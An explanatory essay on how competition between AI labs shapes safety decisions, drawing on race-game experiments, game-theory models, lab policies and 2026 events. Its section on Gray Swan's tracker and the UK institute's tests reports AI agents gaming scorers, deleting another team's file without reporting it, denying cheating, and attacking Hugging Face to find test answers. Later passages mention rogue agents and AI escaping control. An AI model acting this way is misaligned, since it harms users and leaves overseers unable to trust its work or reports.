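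The rival's last move had a clearer effect. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That looks like retaliation or self-defence, but some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start. When the analysis adjusted for such differences, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. This adjustment may overcorrect, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe choices also end up as a reckless pair.

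The experiment can't show whether competition made anyone less careful, since every participant had a rival and could win the same prize. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone or competed for a smaller prize. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt everyone.

### A prize of 100 and a continuing market

The payoffs in each round work a little like a market. When one player is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Unsafe player gets 80 percent of the money and the Safe player gets the rest. But the prize is much larger than these earnings. A player who stayed Safe for nine rounds against an Unsafe rival would earn 5.4 points, while the rival would earn 21.6 and could then win 100 more.

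Suppose the players instead divided the 100 points in proportion to how far each had gone, as companies might divide customers. The player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would have gone 9.5 steps to the rival's 9, and would get 51.4 points instead of 100. In the 90 percent group, that player's expected payoff would fall from 99 to 56, below the 59 from staying Safe. Choosing Unsafe wouldn't raise the expected payoff in the 60 percent group either, and would raise it by only about 2 points in the 10 percent group.

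Most of the temptation to cut corners against a careful rival therefore comes from the prize. This arithmetic supports the claim that a market differs from a race. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not test a divided prize, and people might copy a reckless rival even when doing so loses them money. The researchers cite earlier tournament experiments in which people often took greater risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all.

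The random ending also put pressure on players, because from the fifth round on, a player half a step behind could lose for good at any moment. A lab might feel the same pressure if it thought a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage next month. A company that sells models usually has longer to catch up, as Anthropic did with OpenAI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about labs that believe one lab can win for good than about labs that only want customers.

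### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same two-player game to seven language models, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates were 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for the three Gemini models.

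These averages combine very different patterns of choices. Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent because it chose Unsafe almost every time in the 10 percent group and almost never in the 90 percent group. In every group, people ranged from choosing Safe nearly every time to choosing Unsafe nearly every time. The rival's last move was the best predictor of the next choice for both people and Claude Sonnet 5, while for GPT-5-nano it was the model's position in the race.

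Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs, because all the players split the same benefit in each round. When everyone chose Safe, each player earned 1 point in a two-player race but lost 0.2 in a five-player race. It is therefore unclear from these results whether having more competitors makes each one less careful.

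Position in these larger races had no consistent effect either. With no instructions about risk, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that the pattern reversed because Unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the leaders at any moment include many players that were already reckless. The human data have the same problem, since winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

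It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but worked out how a round had changed the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The other models' choices depended heavily on wording. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, while people's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference. These results are a reason for caution about using such models in place of company executives in simulations of a race.

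### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Company decisions are harder to interpret than moves in a game, because a company may have several reasons for a decision and publish only some of them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests and protects models that could cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in the new version that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

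Before making the adjustment, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would still have to be more protective than its rival's.

The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose a rival's release has already created a 10 percent chance of a disaster, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add half a percentage point. That addition looks small next to the existing risk. If OpenAI's model were the only one of its kind, the same half point would be the whole risk and might be unacceptable. A careless rival can therefore make a second lab's carelessness easier to justify, even though the second lab adds the same amount of risk in both cases.

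Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision. OpenAI gave itself this permission in advance, which shows that it expected pressure from rivals, but not that a rival has made it lower its safeguards. OpenAI didn't say whether its aim would be to keep its customers or its technical lead. The provision seems to fit competition for customers better, since it applies when a rival releases a system rather than builds one in secret. But this inference rests on the single word "releases", and a release could also reveal that a rival had taken the technical lead.

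The Decoder noted that the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, released in 2023. Competition is an obvious explanation, but no particular move by a rival explains the change. The revised framework also relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation would save time even for a company with no competitors, so the length of a review doesn't measure how much checking a lab has given up.

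OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it complies with California and European Union laws, but it still describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including precautions that go beyond what the law requires. An exception in the framework could therefore matter most for these voluntary precautions.

### OpenAI's response to Gemini 3

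Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's models on many public tests. About two weeks later, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. He wanted more people to work on making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. OpenAI postponed other projects, including advertising, and released its GPT-5.2 model on December 11.

The memo is the clearest case of a rival's move changing what a lab did, since it came soon after Google's release and explicitly reassigned staff. It is less clear that Google's release made OpenAI launch GPT-5.2 early. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason the model came out that week. A company has a motive to deny that it rushed a launch, but a frontier model takes months to train, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have come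 before the memo.

OpenAI was competing mainly for customers here. It gave up some early advertising revenue to improve a product that people might otherwise have left for Gemini. The changes in the memo concerned products and staff rather than safety tests, so the episode shows that competition can quickly redirect a lab's effort, but not that it made this lab less careful. The episode also fits the market argument awkwardly, because OpenAI defended its share of today's customers partly by releasing a more capable model.

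### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the commitment as a promise to pause both developing and deploying models if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

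Anthropic dropped that promise on February 24, 2026, and gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026): its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. Biology illustrates the problem with the tests. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick ones, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

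None of these reasons directly mentions a rival's product. Even the difficulty of meeting the requirements alone comes only partly from competition. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest standard of security against theft "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A lab with no competitors would have faced the same obstacle, although it could have waited longer for a solution.

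Anthropic was more direct with reporters. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". A company that weakens a promise has a reason to blame its rivals, because doing so makes the decision look unavoidable. These statements are still evidence that competition mattered, but they can't show how much.

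A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes the concern as a "collective action problem". In Anthropic's view, if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore changed because of what rivals might do, and no particular release by a rival explains the timing of the change.

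The fear Anthropic described is mainly of losing its place at the frontier of research, and with it its influence over how AI develops. Customers matter only indirectly, because their payments fund the research. A lab that only wanted to sell today's models could pause training for longer, since its existing products would keep earning money until rivals' products became clearly better.

The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry. In November, the company said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. At that threshold, the July policy recommends that every developer have a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't steal its models and use them to cause a catastrophe, and strong evidence that its models have no dangerous goals. Anthropic's own, more modest plan includes keeping records of all critical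 development work, testing its models' behaviour systematically and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It has committed to the stricter recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made some precautions depend on their rivals. OpenAI starts with its own requirements and may relax them if a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic starts with what it thinks it can do alone and will do more if its rivals are careful. The starting point matters if nobody moves first. In the race game, two players who copy each other and start with the same move, Safe or Unsafe, keep making that move.

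Anthropic has taken some costly precautions despite competition. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, and it promises to keep or improve them whatever other labs do. It described the cost to the company as reasonable. It also credits its 2023 policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. They might have done so anyway, but rivals can evidently copy each other's safety policies as well as their products. Anthropic gave up the promise that could have hurt its business most, which suggests that competition affects a precaution more when a lab would lose more by taking it alone.

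### Labs that held back

Competition alone does not determine what labs do. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes how both leading labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, held models back in the summer of 2026. OpenAI also said in August that it was pausing development of some models while it looked into possible misalignment. No formal agreement required either company to slow down.

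The pause came a few weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so an accident probably influenced it more than any rival's product did. Siegler also lists less flattering explanations: the labs may have been short of chips or trying to cut spending before selling shares, and cynics suspected that they wanted to make it harder for new competitors to follow them. OpenAI called the pause "pacing", and its stated reason fits the accident, but a company that lacked the chips to continue would also have preferred to talk about safety.

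Even this restraint may have depended on competition. Anthropic and OpenAI held back at about the same time, so neither lost much ground to its closest rival. By Siegler's account, Google had fallen behind again, so both would have had less to lose by waiting. The episode shows that labs don't always go as fast as they can, but it doesn't show that one would have paused while an equally strong rival kept going.

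Being behind affects companies differently. Siegler notes that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon have publicly accepted that others may lead at the frontier, although both companies still train their own models. They have large investments in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they profit if either does well. Their position resembles the shared prize in Tan's model, where a lab that gets part of a rival's winnings has less reason to hurry. Companies may also find it easier to say that the lead doesn't matter when they have little chance of taking it.

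### Cheating by models in the same market

Another way to test the influence of competition is to compare products that face the same competition. The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

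Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked by the user to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

The table's results for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

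| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These companies sell to overlapping customers, yet the worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Competition doesn't force every product down to the same low standard, since a lab can sell a model that rarely cheats and still be one of the two most successful companies in the market.

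The gap doesn't measure how much each company cares about safety, though. Google's own models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, even though the company faced the same rivals with all of them. Much of the spread must therefore come from differences between models, such as their size, age and training. A lab could also work hard to stop a model from cheating and fail.

The results also don't show how often models would cheat if labs didn't compete. Rushed training might have raised every number in the table. Competition might also have lowered some of them, since a business won't keep paying for an agent that deletes its colleagues' files. The seven best-ranked models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend heavily on customers who use agents for real work. Customers may have chosen these companies because their agents are reliable, or the companies' higher revenue may have paid for better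 training. The comparison includes too few companies to separate these explanations.

Cheating also affects customers more directly than some other dangers do. In Gray Swan's separate tests of safeguards against helping with biological weapons, a single attempt to get around them succeeds 2.9 percent of the time for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Neon cheats ten times as often as Astra, but its biological safeguards fail only about twice as often, so a company's record on one danger is a poor guide to its record on another.

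InternetUA mentions research Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in worse ways. If that happens in commercial models, a lab that reduces cheating to please its customers may also make its models safer for everyone else.

Low rates can also depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks earlier in the year. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used another AI model to look for cheating and warned that the model may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher.

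For this reason, OpenAI's position at the top of Gray Swan's table needs particularly careful interpretation. InternetUA describes the July attack on Hugging Face as a case of cheating, because OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra four months later. The company may have trained its newer models differently in response to the accident, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not give an agent the same incentive to cheat as that test did.

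## Whether competing developers can stop together

When Anthropic and OpenAI held models back in the summer of 2026, each acted on its own and could resume at any time. For a longer stop, each lab would have to expect its rivals to stop too. How hard that is depends on what a lab would do if it were sure the others had stopped. Some labs might use the opportunity to win, and a promise alone would not prevent that. A lab that would rather stay stopped needs only proof that its rivals have stopped too.

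### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Game theory has a standard story for each case. In the prisoner's dilemma, police question two partners in crime separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve longer than if both had stayed silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the other to help with the stag does best by helping too, so they settle for rabbits only if they don't trust each other.

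*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, argues that the danger of AI can turn the race, often called a prisoner's dilemma, into a stag hunt. In the essay's model, two developers each choose whether to build a superintelligence or pause. If both pause, nothing changes and each gets 0. If either builds, the first superintelligence has a probability *q*, the chance of doom, of escaping its developer's control, in which case each developer loses *D*. If it stays under control, the developer that built it takes *W* from the other. If both build, each is equally likely to be first.

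Suppose that winning is worth 10 and doom costs 90.

| Developer's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if the chance of doom is 5% | Payoff if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0 | 0 |
| Build | Pause | 5 | −10 |
| Pause | Build | −14 | −26 |
| Build | Build | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 percent, a developer does better by building whatever its rival does. Building yields 5 rather than 0 if the rival pauses, and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival builds. Both developers therefore build, and each expects −4.5 instead of the 0 it would get from a joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a developer whose rival pauses would expect −10 from building, so it pauses too. If the rival builds, building is still less bad than pausing. A joint pause and a joint race are therefore both stable, as in the stag hunt.

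The game changes at the point where building alone stops being worthwhile:

payoff from building alone = (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*

This is negative when *q* is larger than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the table, the threshold is 10 percent. It reaches 50 percent only if winning is as good as doom is bad. The essay uses this formula against Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, who thinks a joint pause can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash reasons that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so the loser never gets to retaliate.

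The harm from losing to a rival doesn't appear in the formula, because the threshold depends on what a developer does when its rival pauses, but it does affect how much trust the developer needs. In the 20 percent column, pausing is the better choice if the developer sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will pause. If the harm from losing were 30 instead of 10, that minimum would rise to 62 percent. Warnings about falling permanently behind therefore make a joint pause harder to reach, but they don't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

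A developer also needs a lot of trust in its rival when the danger is just above the threshold. If the chance of doom were 12 percent and the harm from losing were 10, it would need to be 81 percent sure that its rival would stop. Three labs lead the field, so each has to trust two others. If a lab gives each rival an independent 80 percent chance of stopping, it should expect only a 64 percent chance that both will stop.

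### What a developer would win

The researcher Katja Grace made a related argument in Time in 2023. In an ordinary arms race, a side that gets far enough ahead wins. With AI, Grace wrote, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so a company that rushes can lose even if it finishes first. Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully.

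Grace also listed factors that would determine whether rushing makes sense, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how much one developer's precautions protect the others, and whether coming second means a small loss or a disaster.

The LessWrong essay may be too pessimistic about a pause, because its main model assumes that only the first superintelligence can cause doom. Its author accepts in the comments that if a second one could too, pausing might be best whatever the rival did. If each AI could destroy everyone, and their faults were unrelated, the payoffs in the table would favor pausing, even alone, once each AI's chance of causing doom passed about 11 percent. Above that level, the added risk from building a second AI would outweigh the benefit of a chance to win.

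The main objection, raised by a commenter on the essay, is that some leaders may value winning as much as they fear doom, or more. The winner might shape the whole future according to its own values. An executive who expects to die of old age without superintelligence could also live far longer if it is built quickly.

Under the formula, a leader who put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, would honor a joint pause only if doom seemed at least nine times as bad as winning seemed good. At 25 percent, the top of his range, doom would have to seem at least three times as bad. A leader who thought doom was only as bad as winning was good would build at either figure. The essay argues that most heads of Western labs take the danger seriously enough for a pause to be possible, but its evidence on some of them is thin. Sam Altman has called the chance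 of doom "not zero" and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has called it "probably non-negligible", but neither statement gives a number to use in the formula.

Labs may also see little need for a pause if losing the race would do them little harm. Suppose the chance of doom is 5 percent and the losing lab loses nothing. If both build, each can expect a payoff of 0.25, slightly better than the 0 from pausing together. Neither would then want an agreement, even one a government could enforce perfectly. Market competition may therefore not be safer than a winner-take-all race, because a good income for the runner-up reduces the fear of losing but can also make both labs prefer racing to pausing.

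The public might still want developers to stop. As Grace pointed out, whether Meta beats Microsoft may not matter much to most people, though it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame and money.

### Why each firm wants to stop second

Even two firms that both want to stop may keep going if neither can quickly tell whether the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem by adding a delay to their model of two firms in a market. The firms have reached the point where each would stop if its rival did, but a firm learns of its rival's stop only after some time. Until then, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. Each firm would therefore prefer the other to stop first.

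In one example, a firm's own technological progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent a year, while its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent, and the hazard rate of disaster is 1 a year, so disaster would come after one year on average if both firms kept racing. Each firm would be worth ten times its current yearly profit if both stopped immediately, but only 1.2 times if both raced until disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to three delays.

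| Average time before a firm notices its rival's stop | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| One year | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

If detection takes one month, stopping first is almost as good as stopping second and far better than racing. Neither firm will wait long for the other to stop, because the small advantage of going second isn't worth the danger. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the firms still go past the point where they should have stopped, but the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

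At 15 years, stopping first is worth no more than racing. With any longer delay, a firm that expects its rival to race until it sees proof of a stop will race too, and the race sustains itself until disaster. The paper's condition for this example gives the longest delay at which going first can still pay:

longest delay = (hazard − own gain + rival's damage) ÷ (discount rate × own gain)

Here "own gain" is the 50 percent and "rival's damage" is the 25 percent. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, the limit would fall from 15 years to 7. A more dangerous technology is easier to stop because developers gain less from racing.

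In the example, no firm can fake the signal that it has stopped, which makes detection easier than it would be among AI labs. A lab could announce a stop and keep training in secret, and its rivals might learn the truth only when a new model appeared. The delay that matters is therefore the time until rivals have convincing proof of whether a lab has stopped, such as an inspector's report on what its chips are doing.

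### When a rival might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may face a rival that will never stop. They call such a rival irrational, but it could also be a firm that thinks the danger is small, or one whose owner would accept almost any risk to win.

Two willing firms could agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to continue briefly until it had proof that the other had stopped. Faster detection makes an agreed date harder to keep, because a firm loses less by waiting for that proof. One firm could instead stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster detection helps in this case, because a willing rival will learn of the stop and follow sooner.

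Better monitoring can therefore make it harder for firms to stop together before it makes it easier. In the paper's example, with the same growth rates and hazard as before, each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If detecting a stop takes longer than 2.3 years on average, an agreed date can hold, because a disaster would probably happen before a firm that waited for proof could get it. If detection takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, the risk of waiting is low enough that firms would wait for proof rather than stop on the agreed date, but a rival would still follow too slowly for either firm to go first. Both then race until disaster, even if both were willing to stop. If detection takes less than about seven months, going first becomes worthwhile.

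Those firms need very little trust in each other because the danger is so extreme. If detection takes a month, stopping first is worthwhile even when the chance that the rival is willing to stop is only 5 percent. If the hazard were 0.6, that chance would have to be 14 percent. More trust quickly reduces the risk of an endless race. If each firm sees an even chance that its rival is willing, again with detection in a month, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 0.3 percent.

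Labs that trust each other may agree to stop, but their agreement can't stop a rival that refuses. A lab that pauses while that rival continues loses its customers and still faces the danger from superhuman systems.

### One lab slowing alone

Gan estimates how much a lab could achieve by slowing down while its rivals remain free to continue. If one of the three labs in the main case cut capability research from 50 to 0.06 percent of its compute, the level that a common rule would set for every lab, its rivals would cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent under the common rule, so the lab would achieve about 27 percent of the rule's reduction in risk.

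Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. Removing nearly all of its third of the danger would alone lower the risk to about 61 percent, and the rest comes from its rivals slowing down. By Gan's formulas, the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize also falls, from one in three to about 1 percent. If the lab made a smaller cut, to 10 percent of compute, the risk would be 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if every lab did the same.

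In this model, when one lab slows slightly, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the business that each losing lab keeps. If the prize is relatively large, they slow a little, because each is now more likely to win and has less to gain by hurrying. If it is smaller, they speed up, because the contest between the labs still ahead has become closer. With three labs, the switch comes when the prize is worth three times the business each losing lab keeps. A small act of restraint can therefore work less well in a divided market than in a race for one large prize.

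A joint promise would not hold by itself either. If all three labs cut their research to the common level, each could improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly speeding up again, while bearing only a third of the added danger. Gan's labs therefore need a way to enforce the promise as well as reassurance.

### The labs call for a slower pace

Fudenberg and Koh recount an exchange at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei said he would also prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

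In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab would want to build while everyone else paused. If Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said, they see the situation as a stag hunt. But their statements are weak evidence, because even a lab that intends to build is better off if its rivals pause, and so has a reason to claim that it would join them. In the 20 percent column of the payoff table, a lab that builds gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival also builds. An action that sets a lab back, such as Anthropic's delay of pretraining for security work, is stronger evidence.

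The heads of the leading labs went further on September 12, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 10 a.m. Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet, perhaps within six months. An hour later Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 and Hassabis at 7 p.m. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

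Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of the best models rather than stopping it. Martin attributes the choice of word to fatalism in the industry, where people assume that if someone can invent a technology, someone eventually will. On that assumption, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but a slower pace might give people time to make the technology safe. However, pacing is harder to check than a pause. Everyone can agree on what it means to stop training, but Berkowitz questioned whether the four men even agreed on what "slow" meant.

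Martin says the labs see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. If assurance would be enough, the game is closer to a stag hunt, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a lab would speed ahead even if it knew its rival had slowed. Financial pressure could still push the labs toward a true prisoner's dilemma. AI stocks fell after the September statements, and Martin thinks investors' reaction gives the labs a strong incentive to continue.

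David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that serve the regulated companies. That test would be unfair to a lab in Gan's model, because a lab that slowed down alone would give up almost all of its chance of the prize for about a quarter of the benefit. The test would be fairer if the two companies could slow down together, but they would then need to coordinate, which raises a legal problem.

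Foreign rivals also limit how much American labs are willing to slow down. Amodei wrote that if democracies slowed down by more than their companies' lead over China's, Chinese projects would pull ahead. The best Chinese open-weight models are months behind. In Gan's main case, a common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. By the same formulas, a six-month limit would lower it to roughly 60 percent. A domestic agreement could still help, but much less than one that included China.

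### The antitrust dispute

Within a week of the September statements, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They sued under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who would wait longer for better models.

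The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together, the remarks could suggest that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. But American courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and companies can agree in public that everyone should slow down without agreeing to do it. Competitors don't break the law merely by making similar decisions independently.

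In a stag hunt, each lab needs convincing evidence that its rivals will stop, such as a shared date, an exchange of records or a conditional promise. The same evidence would help an antitrust plaintiff show that the labs had made an agreement. Lawyers may therefore advise labs to avoid the conversations that would make a joint stop possible.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, according to Scripps News. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much wider request, in which AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means building barriers against competitors. The difference between the requests matters because labs could share test results under a narrow waiver without agreeing on how fast to develop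 AI.

Critics outside the government are suspicious too. The writer Cory Doctorow objects that the companies want protection from competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, although it also proposes a way to organize safety talks. The companies would certainly gain something if they all slowed down, because each could sell its current models for longer before a rival made them obsolete, and could spend less on training new ones.

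A rule can both increase the labs' profits and make everyone safer. Gan defines the common rule as the research share that gives the labs the highest combined payoff. Setting research at that share still removes most of the danger, because a catastrophe would destroy the labs' profits too. So evidence that the labs would profit from a slowdown doesn't show that the danger is an excuse.

Gan's result doesn't show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The model doesn't include prices, so it can't be used to predict whether labs that met to discuss their speed would also raise what they charge. Gan thinks the result supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output. American law already does this to some extent. For qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, Justice Department guidance calls for weighing the benefits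 of cooperation against the harm to competition.

A rule's design would show more about its purpose than the motives of the companies asking for it would. A limit on how fast the most advanced labs may go would let slower developers catch up, whereas an expensive license that every newcomer had to buy would protect the leaders from competition. If the labs set the limit themselves, they would consider their own losses from a catastrophe but not everyone else's. A government could consider both, provided the companies' lobbyists didn't write the rule.

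Subscribers who sue over slower progress may not represent the views of most of the public. In a September poll reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55 percent of respondents said slowing AI development would be good.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and the Chinese developers are not on the list.

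The companies promised four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for dangerous skills in biology and for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor will check it again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure any problems get fixed.

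The Accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI and includes no penalties, though it does not rule out later laws. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

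Gan concludes that the Accord would not slow the race in the model, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. The Accord could still reduce the danger if audits made labs do more safety work. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the labs would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

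The Accord could eventually make a common rule easier to enforce. An auditor who already has access to a lab's training records could check how fast it was advancing as well as its safety controls, so rivals would learn sooner if it cheated. But the companies don't have to publish their audit results, and unpublished results won't reassure rivals. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Those meetings could build trust, though Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns of their own.

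### Since the Accord

Over the next two months, the labs showed few signs of slowing down together. Anthropic raised money on the stock market and announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had delayed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Delaying a share sale removes one source of pressure but doesn't necessarily slow research.

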